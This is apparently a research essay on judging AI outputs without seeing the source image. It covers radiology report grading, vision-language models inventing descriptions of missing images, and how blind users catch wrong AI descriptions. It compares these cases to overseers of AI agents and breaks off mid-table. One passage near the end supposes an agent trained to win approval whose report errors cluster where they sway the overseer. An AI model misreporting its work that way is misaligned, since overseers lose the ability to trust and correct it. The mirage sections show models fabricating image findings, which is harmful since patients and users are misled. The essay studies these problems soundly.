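Fytas and colleagues also labelled 735 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, with separate labels for the findings and the impression. Labels from the two sections of the same report had an average kappa of only 0.31. For all four common conditions, the image labels agreed less with the impression than with the findings. For pleural effusion, kappa was 0.45 with the findings and 0.35 with the impression. Some of this disagreement is deliberate, since an impression is supposed to interpret and select, but an overseer who reads only the impression is relying on a description of the findings, which are themselves a description of the image.

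Reports on CT scans also leave out findings. *Incidental findings during lung low‐dose computed tomography cancer screening* followed people screened for lung cancer in Australia and Canada between 2016 and 2021. Reports failed to mention calcium deposits in the heart's arteries for only 32 of the 705 people who had them. But the report's conclusion mentioned severe deposits in just 33 of 71 cases, so a doctor who read only the conclusion would miss more than half of the severe cases. Reports also omitted other findings, including vertebral fractures in 43 of 155 people.

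Reports written for other purposes may mention calcium much less often. *Calcium Hides the Clue*, a study of people who survived a cardiac arrest, found that most of their chest CT reports did not say whether calcium was present. It cites earlier work in which only 44% of reports on patients with known calcium deposits mentioned them. Extracting labels from reports also causes errors in CT data. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), radiologists reviewed 100 cases in which GPT-5.4 disagreed with a public dataset's labels. They judged the model right in 72 and the original label right in 25.

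### Getting more out of the same text

Jain and colleagues also tried to predict the image labels from the impressions. They trained an image model on Stanford X-rays and used it to estimate the probability of each condition in the MIMIC-CXR images. Next, they trained a language model to predict those probabilities from the impressions alone. A statistical step then converted its 14 outputs into a yes or no for each condition. The system, VisualCheXbert, had an average F1 of 0.68 on the Stanford test, between 0.12 and 0.21 higher than the radiologist who read the same impressions.

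This is possible because a report contains clues to things it doesn't mention. In a separate analysis of the radiologist's report labels, the odds of an enlarged cardiomediastinum on the image were 9.6 times as high when the report was labeled positive for cardiomegaly. The odds of a support device were only 0.28 times as high when the report was labeled positive for atelectasis. Jain and colleagues suggest that radiologists tend not to mention atelectasis in intensive care patients, who often have tubes and lines, because there are more urgent things to report.

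But much of the improvement probably comes from learning how the image readers assigned labels. The radiologist was recording what the impression said, under a rule that left parent conditions blank, and was not trying to guess the image label. VisualCheXbert's final step was fitted to the test set's own image labels. For each examination, Jain and colleagues fitted it to the other 499, which excluded the label being predicted but included labels from the same five radiologists. A version that used only cut-offs chosen on a separate set of 200 examinations scored 0.61, which is 0.05 to 0.14 above the radiologist.

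A simpler system supports this interpretation. It learned to map the labels that the CheXpert program had extracted from the impressions to the image labels, without using the text itself. This raised the average F1 from 0.54 to 0.65, most of the way to VisualCheXbert's 0.68.

VisualCheXbert's largest gain was for enlarged cardiomediastinum, where it scored 0.73 and the radiologist scored at most 0.21. But about half of the images were labeled positive for this condition, so a system that ignored the reports and called every image positive would have scored 0.67. Without this condition, the average gain over the radiologist's higher score falls from 0.12 to about 0.06. For pleural effusion, VisualCheXbert scored slightly below the radiologist's higher score.

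Someone who has compared a sample of reports with their images can learn that a hospital rarely mentions enlarged hearts in intensive care, and can stop assuming that a heart is normal when the report doesn't say it is enlarged. They would still have to look at the X-ray to find out whether a particular patient's heart is enlarged.

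## Can an AI-written radiology report be graded without the image?

The usual way to grade an AI-written radiology report is to compare it with a radiologist's report on the same image, called the *reference*. A metric or judge model counts the differences between the two texts without seeing the image. This is a good way to find where the reports disagree, but it treats the reference as the truth and can't show whether the AI model used the image at all.

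### Comparing the AI's report with a radiologist's

Early metrics counted the words that two reports shared, so they penalized harmless rewording and could miss a change from "left" to "right". Many newer metrics, such as GREEN, ask a language model to list the errors. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) splits this task into three steps so that a radiologist can check each decision.

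First, a language model extracts the findings from each report separately. A finding is the smallest statement that could affect the patient's care, such as "small left pleural effusion" or "no pneumothorax". The model records details such as the side of the body and any measurements, and rates each finding as critical, urgent, notable or routine. The rating of a negative finding depends on the doctor's question. If the doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), "no pulmonary embolism" is critical.

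Next, the model matches findings about the same abnormality in the same organ, even if they contradict each other. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" count as a match, so the AI gets one error for the contradiction instead of two, an omission and an invention.

Finally, fixed rules and a judge model grade each match on ten attributes, including location, severity and certainty. Findings that appear only in the reference count as omissions, unless they are routine normal statements. Abnormal findings that appear only in the AI's report count as unsupported. The main score is the number of significant errors, meaning all errors above the routine level. In this example from the paper, the doctor wants to rule out a pulmonary embolism, and the AI's report has three significant errors:

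| Radiologist's report | AI's report | Significant error? |
|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Yes, omitted |
| Moderate pulmonary edema | No pulmonary edema | Yes, contradicted |
| Not mentioned | Pneumonia in the right lung | Yes, unsupported |
| Moderate effusions on both sides | Small right and moderate left effusions | No |
| Mildly enlarged heart | Mildly enlarged heart | No |
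| Worsening wear in the spine | Stable wear in the spine | No |

Three radiologists audited 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 examinations. They confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but they agreed that an error was significant in only 75 of the 100 cases where RadMatch had rated it so. Radiologists also disagree with one another about which errors are significant. On 300 CT reports with planted errors, the rank correlation between two radiologists' counts of significant errors was only 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. RadMatch's correlation with the radiologists was 0.45.

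Splitting the task into steps did not make the counts much more accurate. On most tests, the same judge model agreed with radiologists about as well when a single prompt asked it for the number of significant errors. The steps do let someone trace each error to a particular pair of findings. The auditors worked from the two reports, so their high confirmation rates show that RadMatch compares texts reliably, but they don't show that the errors it counts are errors about the patient.

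Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to grade 13 AI models on CT scans and 10 on chest X-rays. Their baseline was a template that gives every patient the same report, listing only normal findings, so it misses every abnormality but never invents one. In 38 of the 41 CT runs, each of one model on one dataset, the model made more significant errors than the template, by up to 3.2 per report. Only two runs beat the template. The CT models correctly reported at most 38% of the significant findings and added 0.4 to 3.2 unsupported ones per report.

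The best chest X-ray models did better. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent-2 averaged 2.08 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the template. But only 6 of the 30 X-ray runs beat the template.

Some of the unsupported findings seem to come from patterns in the training data rather than the scan. On one dataset, a CT model called Merlin reported a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 84% of examinations, and in 86% of those whose reference report described a prostate.

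### What the grade inherits from the reference

RadMatch counts an abnormality as absent if the radiologist's reference report doesn't mention it. It therefore penalizes an AI model for correctly reporting an effusion the radiologist left out, but not for leaving it out too. Both cases are probably common, given how many X-ray findings radiologists leave out of their reports.

Some of the CT models' unsupported findings may therefore be real. On two of the datasets, though, 43% to 69% of the best-placed run's unsupported findings would have to be real for it to match the template. That seems like a lot for radiologists to have left out of their reports, especially when the findings are significant, but we can't tell whether they did without checking the scans.

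Judge models also have trouble with omissions even when the reference mentions the finding. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, had GPT-4.1 insert one to three false findings into some reports and delete one to three real ones from others. The judge models caught most of the false findings but undercounted the deletions when a report had more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the rank correlation between the number of errors planted and the number detected was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and about 0.75 for deletions.

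The style of the reference report also affects the grade. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces REREF, a method for rewriting a reference report without changing its clinical meaning. A language model makes one of 12 kinds of change, such as condensing the normal findings or adding headings, and a second step checks that the diagnosis and its implications for treatment are the same. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found only six with differences that could change a clinical decision.

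Jeong and colleagues then graded nine report-writing models against the original and rewritten references. The models' reports stayed the same, but the models' rankings changed. On MIMIC-CXR, scored with a composite metric called RadCliQ-v1, condensing the normal findings in the references moved CheXOne from third place to first and Libra from first to second. Libra had a statistically significant lead over CheXOne with the original references. It kept that lead under only two of the 12 kinds of rewriting, tied under four and fell significantly behind under six.

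In one X-ray report, for example, the AI missed a small granuloma (an old, healed nodule) but correctly ruled out problems in the lining of the lungs. GREEN scored the report 0.833 against a reference that listed the normal findings separately, and 0 against an equivalent reference that summarized them.

The CRIMSON metric was the most stable overall, partly because it ignores normal findings. So it also can't penalize a report that fails to rule out a pulmonary embolism when the doctor asked about one. RadMatch's rule of excusing only routine normal statements might keep scores stable and still catch that omission, though Jeong and colleagues did not test the rule.

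### Grading the report against the X-ray

A reference report is also unavailable when a hospital would most need a grade, because when the AI is drafting the report, no radiologist has written one yet. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the draft with the X-ray itself, using a vision-language model (an AI model that accepts both images and text).

RadRef asks this model two opposite questions about each of 69 possible findings, for instance whether an effusion is present and whether the chest is free of one. It combines the answers into a probability, so a model that says yes to both ends up near 50%. A second vision-language model writes five descriptions of the X-ray without any prompting about particular findings. If four of the five mention an effusion, RadRef raises its probability to at least 80%. A language model then marks whether the draft asserts,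 denies or doesn't mention each finding. If b is the probability that the finding is present, the draft's score for it is:

- b − 3/4 for asserting it
- 1/4 − b for denying it
- 0 for not mentioning it

With b = 0.80, asserting the effusion adds 0.05 to the score, denying it subtracts 0.55, and leaving it out adds nothing. RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to the doctor's question and to probabilities far from 50%. It then divides the total by the highest total possible for that X-ray, so a draft that omits a finding loses the credit it would have received for a correct statement.

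Schwartz and colleagues tested RadRef on ReXVal, a dataset of 50 X-rays with four candidate reports each. Six radiologists had counted the errors in each report. When RadRef gave two reports on the same X-ray different scores, it ranked them in the same order as the radiologists 73.1% of the time. But it gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs, and counting each tie as half right lowers the agreement to 64.3%.

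On pairs without ties, GREEN reached 73.9% and CRIMSON 76.9%, both with access to the reference report. For omissions alone, RadRef reached 70.2%, GREEN 68.5% and CRIMSON 68.7%, which are too close to separate statistically. This comparison may understate RadRef's performance, because the ReXVal radiologists judged the candidates against the reference report, so their error counts probably leave out any finding missing from it.

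The results were weaker on 100 reports written by AI models. Two radiologists counted the errors in each report. RadRef's ranking by omissions matched the first radiologist's on 64.1% of pairs and the second's on 53.0%, which is not clearly better than chance. The two radiologists agreed with each other on 63% to 66% of pairs. For false findings, the main RadRef score did no better than chance at matching either radiologist.

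RadRef also doesn't grade the side of the body, the severity of a finding or its change over time, so a report that put an effusion on the wrong side could get full marks. Findings outside the list of 69 don't count either. RadRef relies on another AI model's output instead of a radiologist's report, and replacing that model with a different one lowered the 73.1% to 68.6%. Schwartz and colleagues checked that the image affected the grades by pairing reports with other patients' X-rays, and agreement with the radiologists fell. This check is important because vision-language models can describe images they have never received.

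### Descriptions of images that don't exist

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked AI models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, from brain scans to car number plates. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models confidently described visual details 90% to 100% of the time.

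Asadi and colleagues use the term *mirage* for a model's description of an image it was never given. They distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, such as an invented detail in a description of a real image. Without an X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a complete chest X-ray report describing clear lungs, a normal heart and no acute abnormality. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd.

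An image can go missing because an upload fails or software drops the file between two steps. A model can then invent alarming findings. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, telling it that an image was attached when none was. It named a disease more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis, and its answers included heart attacks and melanoma.

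The models also did well on image-based tests without the images. Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across four models and six tests, each model's average ratio was between 70% and 80%, and ratios on individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%. Lucky guesses account for some of the accuracy without images. A model that scores 80% with images on four-option questions would have a ratio of 31% if it guessed without them. The rest can come from clues in the question, knowledge of which diseases are common, and test questions that leaked into the training data. The models may still use images when they have them, but a high score on these tests is weak evidence that they do.

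The researchers trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test on chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the test's answers can often be predicted without the X-rays, though the radiologists presumably had not practised on 100,000 of its questions. The model also explained its answers, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the test's own, so an overseer reading them would have found a plausible account of an X-ray the model never received.

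### Running the model with and without the image

Reading the report more carefully doesn't solve this problem, because a mirage can be fluent, consistent and even correct. GPT-5's normal chest report would be accurate for many real patients. Asadi and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning didn't help either, because it described visual features the same way with or without an image.

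An overseer who can run the model can test it better by asking the same question with and without the image. If the answers hardly change over many cases, the model is not relying on the image. Merlin's reports of hysterectomies are similar evidence, because they appeared about as often in examinations that showed a prostate as in others.

In the run without the image, testers should not tell the model that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 this and asked for a best guess, it was less accurate in most categories than when they left the image out without saying so. Test designers who use the "best guess" method to find questions that don't need an image will therefore miss some.

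The comparison is less conclusive for a single answer. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) labels an answer mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model instead responds that it needs the image. Many other cases are ambiguous, because a different answer may reflect the image or may be another mirage. Even a close match can mislead, since a model that correctly identifies a normal chest may write the same report it would have invented without the image. If the image does change the answer, the new answer can still be wrong.

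Asadi and colleagues also used the comparison to filter three existing tests. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of each test. The models' ranking changed on two of the tests. On a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck as well as predictable ones, so these scores are useful only for comparing the three models.

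Newer models still produce mirages. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. They paired each question in turn with the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of a different kind, and a black image. The models answered without the right image in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases. Only three quarters of the cases lacked the right image, so 75% is the maximum, and even the most cautious model answered about 76% of the questions it should have declined.

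Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training allows this. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Training minimizes a loss that measures how badly the model predicts A. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is:

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q, V) = I(A; V|Q)

If the question already makes the answer predictable, the image adds little information about the answer, so training gives the model little reason to use it. Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer when it gets one.

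Ahmed and colleagues added questions with blank or wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. They also trained the models to tell the right image for a question from wrong ones. Across ten models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the rest involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The training also made the models refuse some valid images. In four training runs of one model, it refused 3.5% to 25.0% of them.

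### Errors that a reader can find in the text

A reader can find some errors without the image or a reference. A report may describe a fracture of the left wrist in its findings and the right wrist in its impression, or it may rule out an effusion and then recommend draining it. With the patient's record, a reader can also catch a mention of a hysterectomy in a man or a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. With the doctor's request, they can check whether the report answers what the doctor asked, such as whether the patient has a pulmonary embolism. These checks take little effort, and a language model could do them on every report. But a contradiction shows only that one of two statements is wrong, and the reader may need the image to find out which.

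A report can also be consistent and wrong. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) give examples from a comparison of their company's model with general-purpose ones. Claude Opus 4.7 placed a left-lung mass in the right lung and described the nearby anatomy on that side. On a follow-up X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, the same model missed a large effusion and invented two catheters, describing where each tip lay and concluding that both were in satisfactory positions. Gemini 3 Flash misread an X-ray of heart failure as sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and cited enlarged lymph nodes that were not there. The company chose these cases, so they don't show how common such errors are.

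Without the image, a reader can catch a left-right error only if the report is inconsistent about the side. Invented and missing findings are even harder to catch, because the rest of the report can read normally. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 screen the planted errors for plausibility, and an expert who read 100 of the altered cases judged only 6 implausible.

Comparing several AI reports on the same image can reveal some of these errors. Three models placed the lung mass on the left, and Claude Opus 4.7 placed it on the right. Someone who read all four answers would know that at least one was wrong, but they would have to open the X-ray to be sure which.

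## Can blind users tell when an image description is wrong?

Blind users catch some wrong descriptions, mainly those that clash with something they already know. In an experiment that counted their successes, they noticed about half of the errors. Their experience is useful evidence about description-only judging because they judge images through text every day, and most of them can't look at the image to check. ("Blind" here includes people with low vision, who took part in most of the studies.)

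### From alt text to conversation

Many blind people use a *screen reader*, software that reads the screen aloud. When it reaches an image, it reads the *alt text*, a description attached to the image. Alt text is often missing, so by 2016 companies had begun to generate captions automatically, usually as a single sentence or a list of keywords. Today a user can photograph a jar with an app such as Be My AI or Microsoft's Seeing AI, hear a paragraph about it and ask follow-up questions.

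In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind people in the United States who use AI tools that describe images. About 77% used AI to identify products at least once a week, and 45% relied mostly on AI to read medication labels. More than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

The descriptions are often wrong. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study of one conversational app, found that 311 of the app's 549 answers to users' questions (56.6%) were correct.

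### Early experiments with short captions

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind people go through 14 tweets with automatic captions (*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, 2017). Four captions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned the participants some would be. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that "our best days are behind us". The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, but the photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One participant made sense of the caption by supposing the skateboarder was an old man. She had said she only half trusted captions and normally checked photos with her daughter before sharing them, but she would probably have shared this one.

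MacLeod and colleagues then tested different warnings online with 100 blind people. Some captions came with a statement of confidence ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others with a statement of doubt ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Four captions, all at least partly wrong, clashed with their tweets. Average trust in these four was 1.8 on a three-point scale with the doubtful wording and 2.0 with the confident wording. The difference is small, and the analysis seems to have treated each person's four ratings as if they came from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

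Such warnings also depend on the system's confidence, which was 98% when it captioned an alligator on a golf course as a horse. Some wrong captions also matched the text of their tweets. One tweet asking for wildlife photos had a caption about a bear swimming, and a reader could not have detected from the text that the photo showed two otters.

Salisbury, Kamar and Morris (2017), in *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text*, tested whether human help could correct a wrong caption. They paired a crowd worker who could see a tweet's image with one who couldn't. The second worker asked questions about the image and then wrote a description of it. The pairs held 255 conversations about 85 tweets, starting with no caption, an automatic caption or a caption that a person had corrected. In a separate test, workers wrote descriptions from other people's answers to eight set questions, such as who was in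 the image and what they were doing. New raters then scored all the texts for helpfulness from 1 to 5, before and after seeing the image:

| Text | Score before seeing the image | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic caption | 2.91 | 1.85 |
| Corrected caption | 3.63 | 3.74 |
| Description after a conversation that began with no caption | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Description after a conversation that began with an automatic caption | 3.92 | 3.64 |
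| Description after a conversation that began with a corrected caption | 3.81 | 3.83 |
| Description from answers to the set questions | 3.42 | 4.10 |

Raters preferred the corrected captions to the automatic ones by 0.72 points without the image and by 1.89 points with it, so they detected less than half of the difference from the text alone.

Salisbury and colleagues conclude that even a conversation can't fully undo the harm of a wrong caption. Their figures support a narrower claim, that automatic captions made the descriptions more misleading but not clearly less accurate. Before seeing the image, raters scored descriptions that began with an automatic caption higher than those that began with none, but after seeing it they scored the two almost the same.

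*AI and Accessibility* (Morris, 2020) later summarized this as a finding about blind users, but sighted crowd workers had played the blind users. When seven blind people held similar conversations, starting from automatic captions, raters scored their descriptions 3.83 before seeing the image and 3.80 after, so the misleading effect barely appeared in this small group.

The set questions gave the best results once raters could see the image. One likely reason is that a fixed list covers things the person without the image wouldn't think to ask about.

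In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how often blind people notice when a phone app misidentifies an object. They sent 15 grocery items to the homes of 12 blind people, who used the app to identify each item twice. The app named the item correctly 76% of the time. On average, participants noticed 49% of the wrong names, and they did no better in the second round. They seldom rejected a correct name, so the names they accepted were right about 86% of the time.

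These participants held the items in their hands and knew which 15 products to expect, so they had more help than most readers of a description get. But a can of Coke feels the same as a can of Diet Coke. People who miss errors also can't learn how common those errors are. Hong and Kacorri asked participants about each app they regularly used. One participant said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know," but in 6 of 20 cases the answer was that the app never made mistakes.

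### Why one wrong detail is hard to find in a long description

An error in a one-sentence caption often makes the whole caption wrong, which gives the reader a chance to notice that it doesn't fit. A paragraph may contain twenty claims and only one error, such as a wrong number from a chart, and the correct claims around the error make it more believable. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a description with 20 claims has a 33% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰).

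An image description can be wrong about a detail that matters. An app told one of Garg and colleagues' respondents that canned pears were canned peaches, and the respondent's husband is severely allergic to peaches. The app was right that the can contained fruit, and the respondent could not have discovered the mistake from the feel of the can or its place in the kitchen.

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines long answers to 600 questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. The original answers from crowd workers averaged fewer than two words, while those from the model GPT-4V averaged 73. Blind raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did. Sighted people who rated the answers without seeing the image were not a good substitute for blind raters, which is another reason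 to be cautious about Salisbury and colleagues' results.

Long answers can also hide that a photo lacks the information needed to answer the question. Crowd workers had marked 230 of the 600 questions as unanswerable, often because the photo was blurred or showed the wrong thing. Human experts acknowledged that they couldn't fully answer in 56% of these cases, compared with 14% for Gemini. Newer models may do better, but the models that Miah and colleagues tested in 2026 still answered most questions that came with a wrong or blank image.

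### Comparing several descriptions of one image

A reader who can't see the image can still compare several descriptions of it. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind people who regularly used AI descriptions. The researchers chose nine difficult images, including blurry photos, a map, a chart and pictures that called for judgments of taste. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times.

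Each participant judged three images in each of three conditions: with a single description, with a list of all nine descriptions, and with two texts that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had made from the nine. One text merged the nine into a single description with the alternatives marked, such as "a small side table or a nightstand". The other summarized where the models agreed, where they disagreed and what only one had mentioned.

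Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims, meaning claims that were false, speculative or a matter of opinion. The researchers then checked the claims against the image:

| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Correctly flagged as false or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
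| Matters of opinion or irrelevant comments | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Average rating of reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With one description, participants flagged about one claim for every two images. With the merged text and summary, they flagged 4.9 times as many, and the flags were no less accurate. Of the flags that weren't opinions or irrelevant comments, 78% were correct with one description and 88% with the merged text and summary.

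Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so participants didn't necessarily catch five times as large a share of the errors. The lower reliability ratings were probably justified for these images, which Chen and colleagues had picked because models struggle with them. On easy images, though, the same display might make people doubt good descriptions.

Participants also used different clues in each condition. With several descriptions, they based about 95% of their flags on inconsistencies. With a single description, the most common complaint was a lack of detail (13 of 24 flags), and another five flags were about tentative wording. Relying on these clues favours specific, confident descriptions, whether or not the details are true. One participant trusted a description of a chart because it contained no "perhaps" and "sounded more factual", though that description was among the worst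 for factual errors.

Comparison also led to some false alarms. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. The other models had described different parts of the map and hadn't contradicted the statement.

The method needs nine descriptions per image and another model to combine them, and that model can make its own mistakes. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list of nine too much to process, since a screen reader user has to listen to the descriptions one after another and remember the differences. Some found the merged text overwhelming too. Eleven preferred the summary to every other format.

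### When the descriptions agree

Comparing two descriptions of an image reveals an error when they contradict each other, but not when both are wrong in the same way. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said she felt "pretty secure" about the points on which all the models agreed. She has less reason to feel secure if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each misidentify 25% of blurry photos. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56.25% of photos and both are wrong on 6.25%. An answer they agree on is then wrong at most 10% of the time, even if two wrong models always give the same wrong answer. But if both models make the same mistakes on the same photos, they always agree and are wrong 25% of the time, so the second model adds no information.

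Real models share at least some failures. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind people. The best, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of the products in clear photos and 75% in photos with problems such as blur or bad framing. The paper includes six photos in which sighted people can recognize the product but none of the models described it fully and accurately. The models didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer, and six chosen examples can't show how common such failures are. But blur makes a label harder for every model to read, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

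Running one model several times is an even weaker test. It can expose a guess that changes from run to run, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

### The checks that users devise

Blind users had been comparing descriptions for years before researchers built tools for it. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people about how they decide what to trust. One scans a product's barcode before listening to the AI's description. Another takes three or four photos from different angles and believes an answer such as "bottle" if the AI gives it three times. A third asks the app whether it is sure, and recalled one app that changed its description of a shirt from red to maroon. For money or documents, some give up on AI and call a human volunteer.

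Users also test apps on things they already know. In a two-week diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 16 people submitted 316 photos, and 38 of these were tests. One man photographed his kitchen sink and was disappointed that the description left out the dishes. He could check the description directly because he knew what was in the sink. He learned how the app performed on sinks, but not whether its next description would be right.

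Each check can reveal some errors and not others:

| Check | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Taking another photo | Errors caused by glare, blur or a bad angle | Errors the model makes from every angle |
| Asking again | Guesses that change between answers | A stable error, or which of two answers is right |
| Using a second app | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make |
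| Touch, weight or smell | A wrong shape, size or material | Colours, printed text and anything out of reach |
| Context | Claims that clash with what the user knows | Wrong details that fit |
| Scanning the barcode | The wrong product name | The expiry date or the condition of the product |
| Asking a sighted person | Most visible errors | Errors in details that nobody thinks to ask about |

The barcode and the sense of touch are valuable because they don't depend on an AI model looking at a photo. The first three checks all do, so they are more likely to repeat the original mistake.

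All these checks take effort, and users save them for cases where an error would matter. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study double-checks medicine but doesn't care whether a can is Coke or Pepsi. In the 2026 diary study, many participants avoided follow-up questions because repeated prompting took too long or speaking to a phone in public was awkward.

Some users also blame themselves for the app's errors. Sakib and colleagues' participants often attributed a wrong answer to bad lighting or to holding the camera at the wrong distance. They were partly right, since Garg and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply on poor photos. But a user who blames every error on the photo will keep trusting a model that also fails on good photos.

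### What accurate descriptions leave out

Most of these checks test what a description says, so they are little use for finding what it leaves out. When Garg and colleagues asked respondents how often various errors occurred, the most frequent was an accurate caption that lacked critical information. One respondent's app would read out everything on a lipstick except the name of the colour.

Users sometimes have to draw conclusions from what a description doesn't mention. A participant in Gonzalez and colleagues' study wanted to enter a chapel alone. The description of her photo mentioned no people, so she concluded that the chapel was empty. The photo does show empty pews, but how far she could trust her conclusion depended on how reliably the app mentions people when they are present.

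In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) studied what problems remain when descriptions contain no false claims. Sighted researchers acted as an AI assistant and read prepared descriptions of 3D models, such as a dragon figurine, to ten blind people. The participants could ask questions, and they built a clay copy to show what they had understood. They then asked for one change to the model, as if instructing an AI system.

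Many participants had formed a good general idea of the object, but six of the ten became unsure when they had to specify a change. They hadn't noticed until then that they didn't know whether the model already had features that would conflict with the change. One wanted to add claws to the dragon but didn't know whether it already had any. Another wondered whether the front of a building had an inscription.

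Longer descriptions would not easily solve this. Every participant found the overviews overwhelming, though nearly all also wanted more detail. The researchers could answer questions only from their scripts, so an assistant able to examine the model would have filled some of the gaps. But participants would still have had to think to ask, and several found it hard to work out what to ask.

### How far the comparison with AI oversight goes

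Blind users have some advantages over people who supervise AI systems. They usually choose the question, so they can notice when the answer lacks the detail they need. By contrast, the sales manager in the first section never thought to ask about August. Blind users also tend to know the setting. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, 78% of the photos came from homes and other living spaces, and users had often touched an object before they photographed it. Someone who approves a change to forty unfamiliar files has much less to compare the summary with.

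An app that describes a jar also gains little by making the jar seem better than it is, whereas an AI agent that reports on its own work may have been trained to win approval. The agent's errors could then be concentrated in the details that affect the overseer's verdict, and could match what the overseer expects. Blind users struggle to detect such errors even when nobody is trying to mislead them. For all these reasons, a detection rate of about half may be optimistic for overseers who read agents' reports.

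Overseers have a large advantage over blind users because they can usually look at the output itself. Even if they inspect only a sample, they can learn how often the descriptions are wrong and what they tend to omit. Blind users learn that a description is wrong only when a sighted person happens to notice the mistake or when it has consequences.

Some of the users' checks also work differently with agents. Sakib and colleagues point out that a user can't take three photos of an agent's scheduling decision, and that calling a human volunteer doesn't help once the agent has sent the message or confirmed the purchase. Running the agent again produces a new piece of work, whereas a second photo shows the same jar from another angle. Having another model describe the log of the original run is closer to taking a second photo, and it can expose mistakes in the first report as long as the second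 model doesn't share them.

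## How much of an image survives in its caption?

Blind users rarely find out how much a description left out, but researchers can measure it with two AI models. The first captions an image without access to the questions that will be asked about it. The second answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. If a model given the image answers the same questions well, most of the second model's errors come from the caption or from how it read the caption.

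### Losses on CaptionQA

Yang and colleagues built CaptionQA from 657 images and 33,027 questions, about 50 per image. The images cover four domains: everyday photos, documents, shopping pages, and scenes where a robot might have to act. The researchers listed 69 kinds of information a user might need, such as a product's material or whether a door is open, and had AI models write questions about each kind. They dropped questions that a text-only model too often answered correctly without the image. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the rest, and people reviewed any question where the two models disagreed or found a problem.

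On the CaptionQA score, which gives partial credit for "Cannot answer from the caption", GPT-5's captions came first with 90.3%. For the comparison with images, Yang and colleagues used plain accuracy, which gives no credit for "cannot answer". The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the answers came from its caption instead of the image:

| Model | Everyday photos | Documents | Shopping pages | Robotics scenes | Average |
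|---|---|---|---|---|---|
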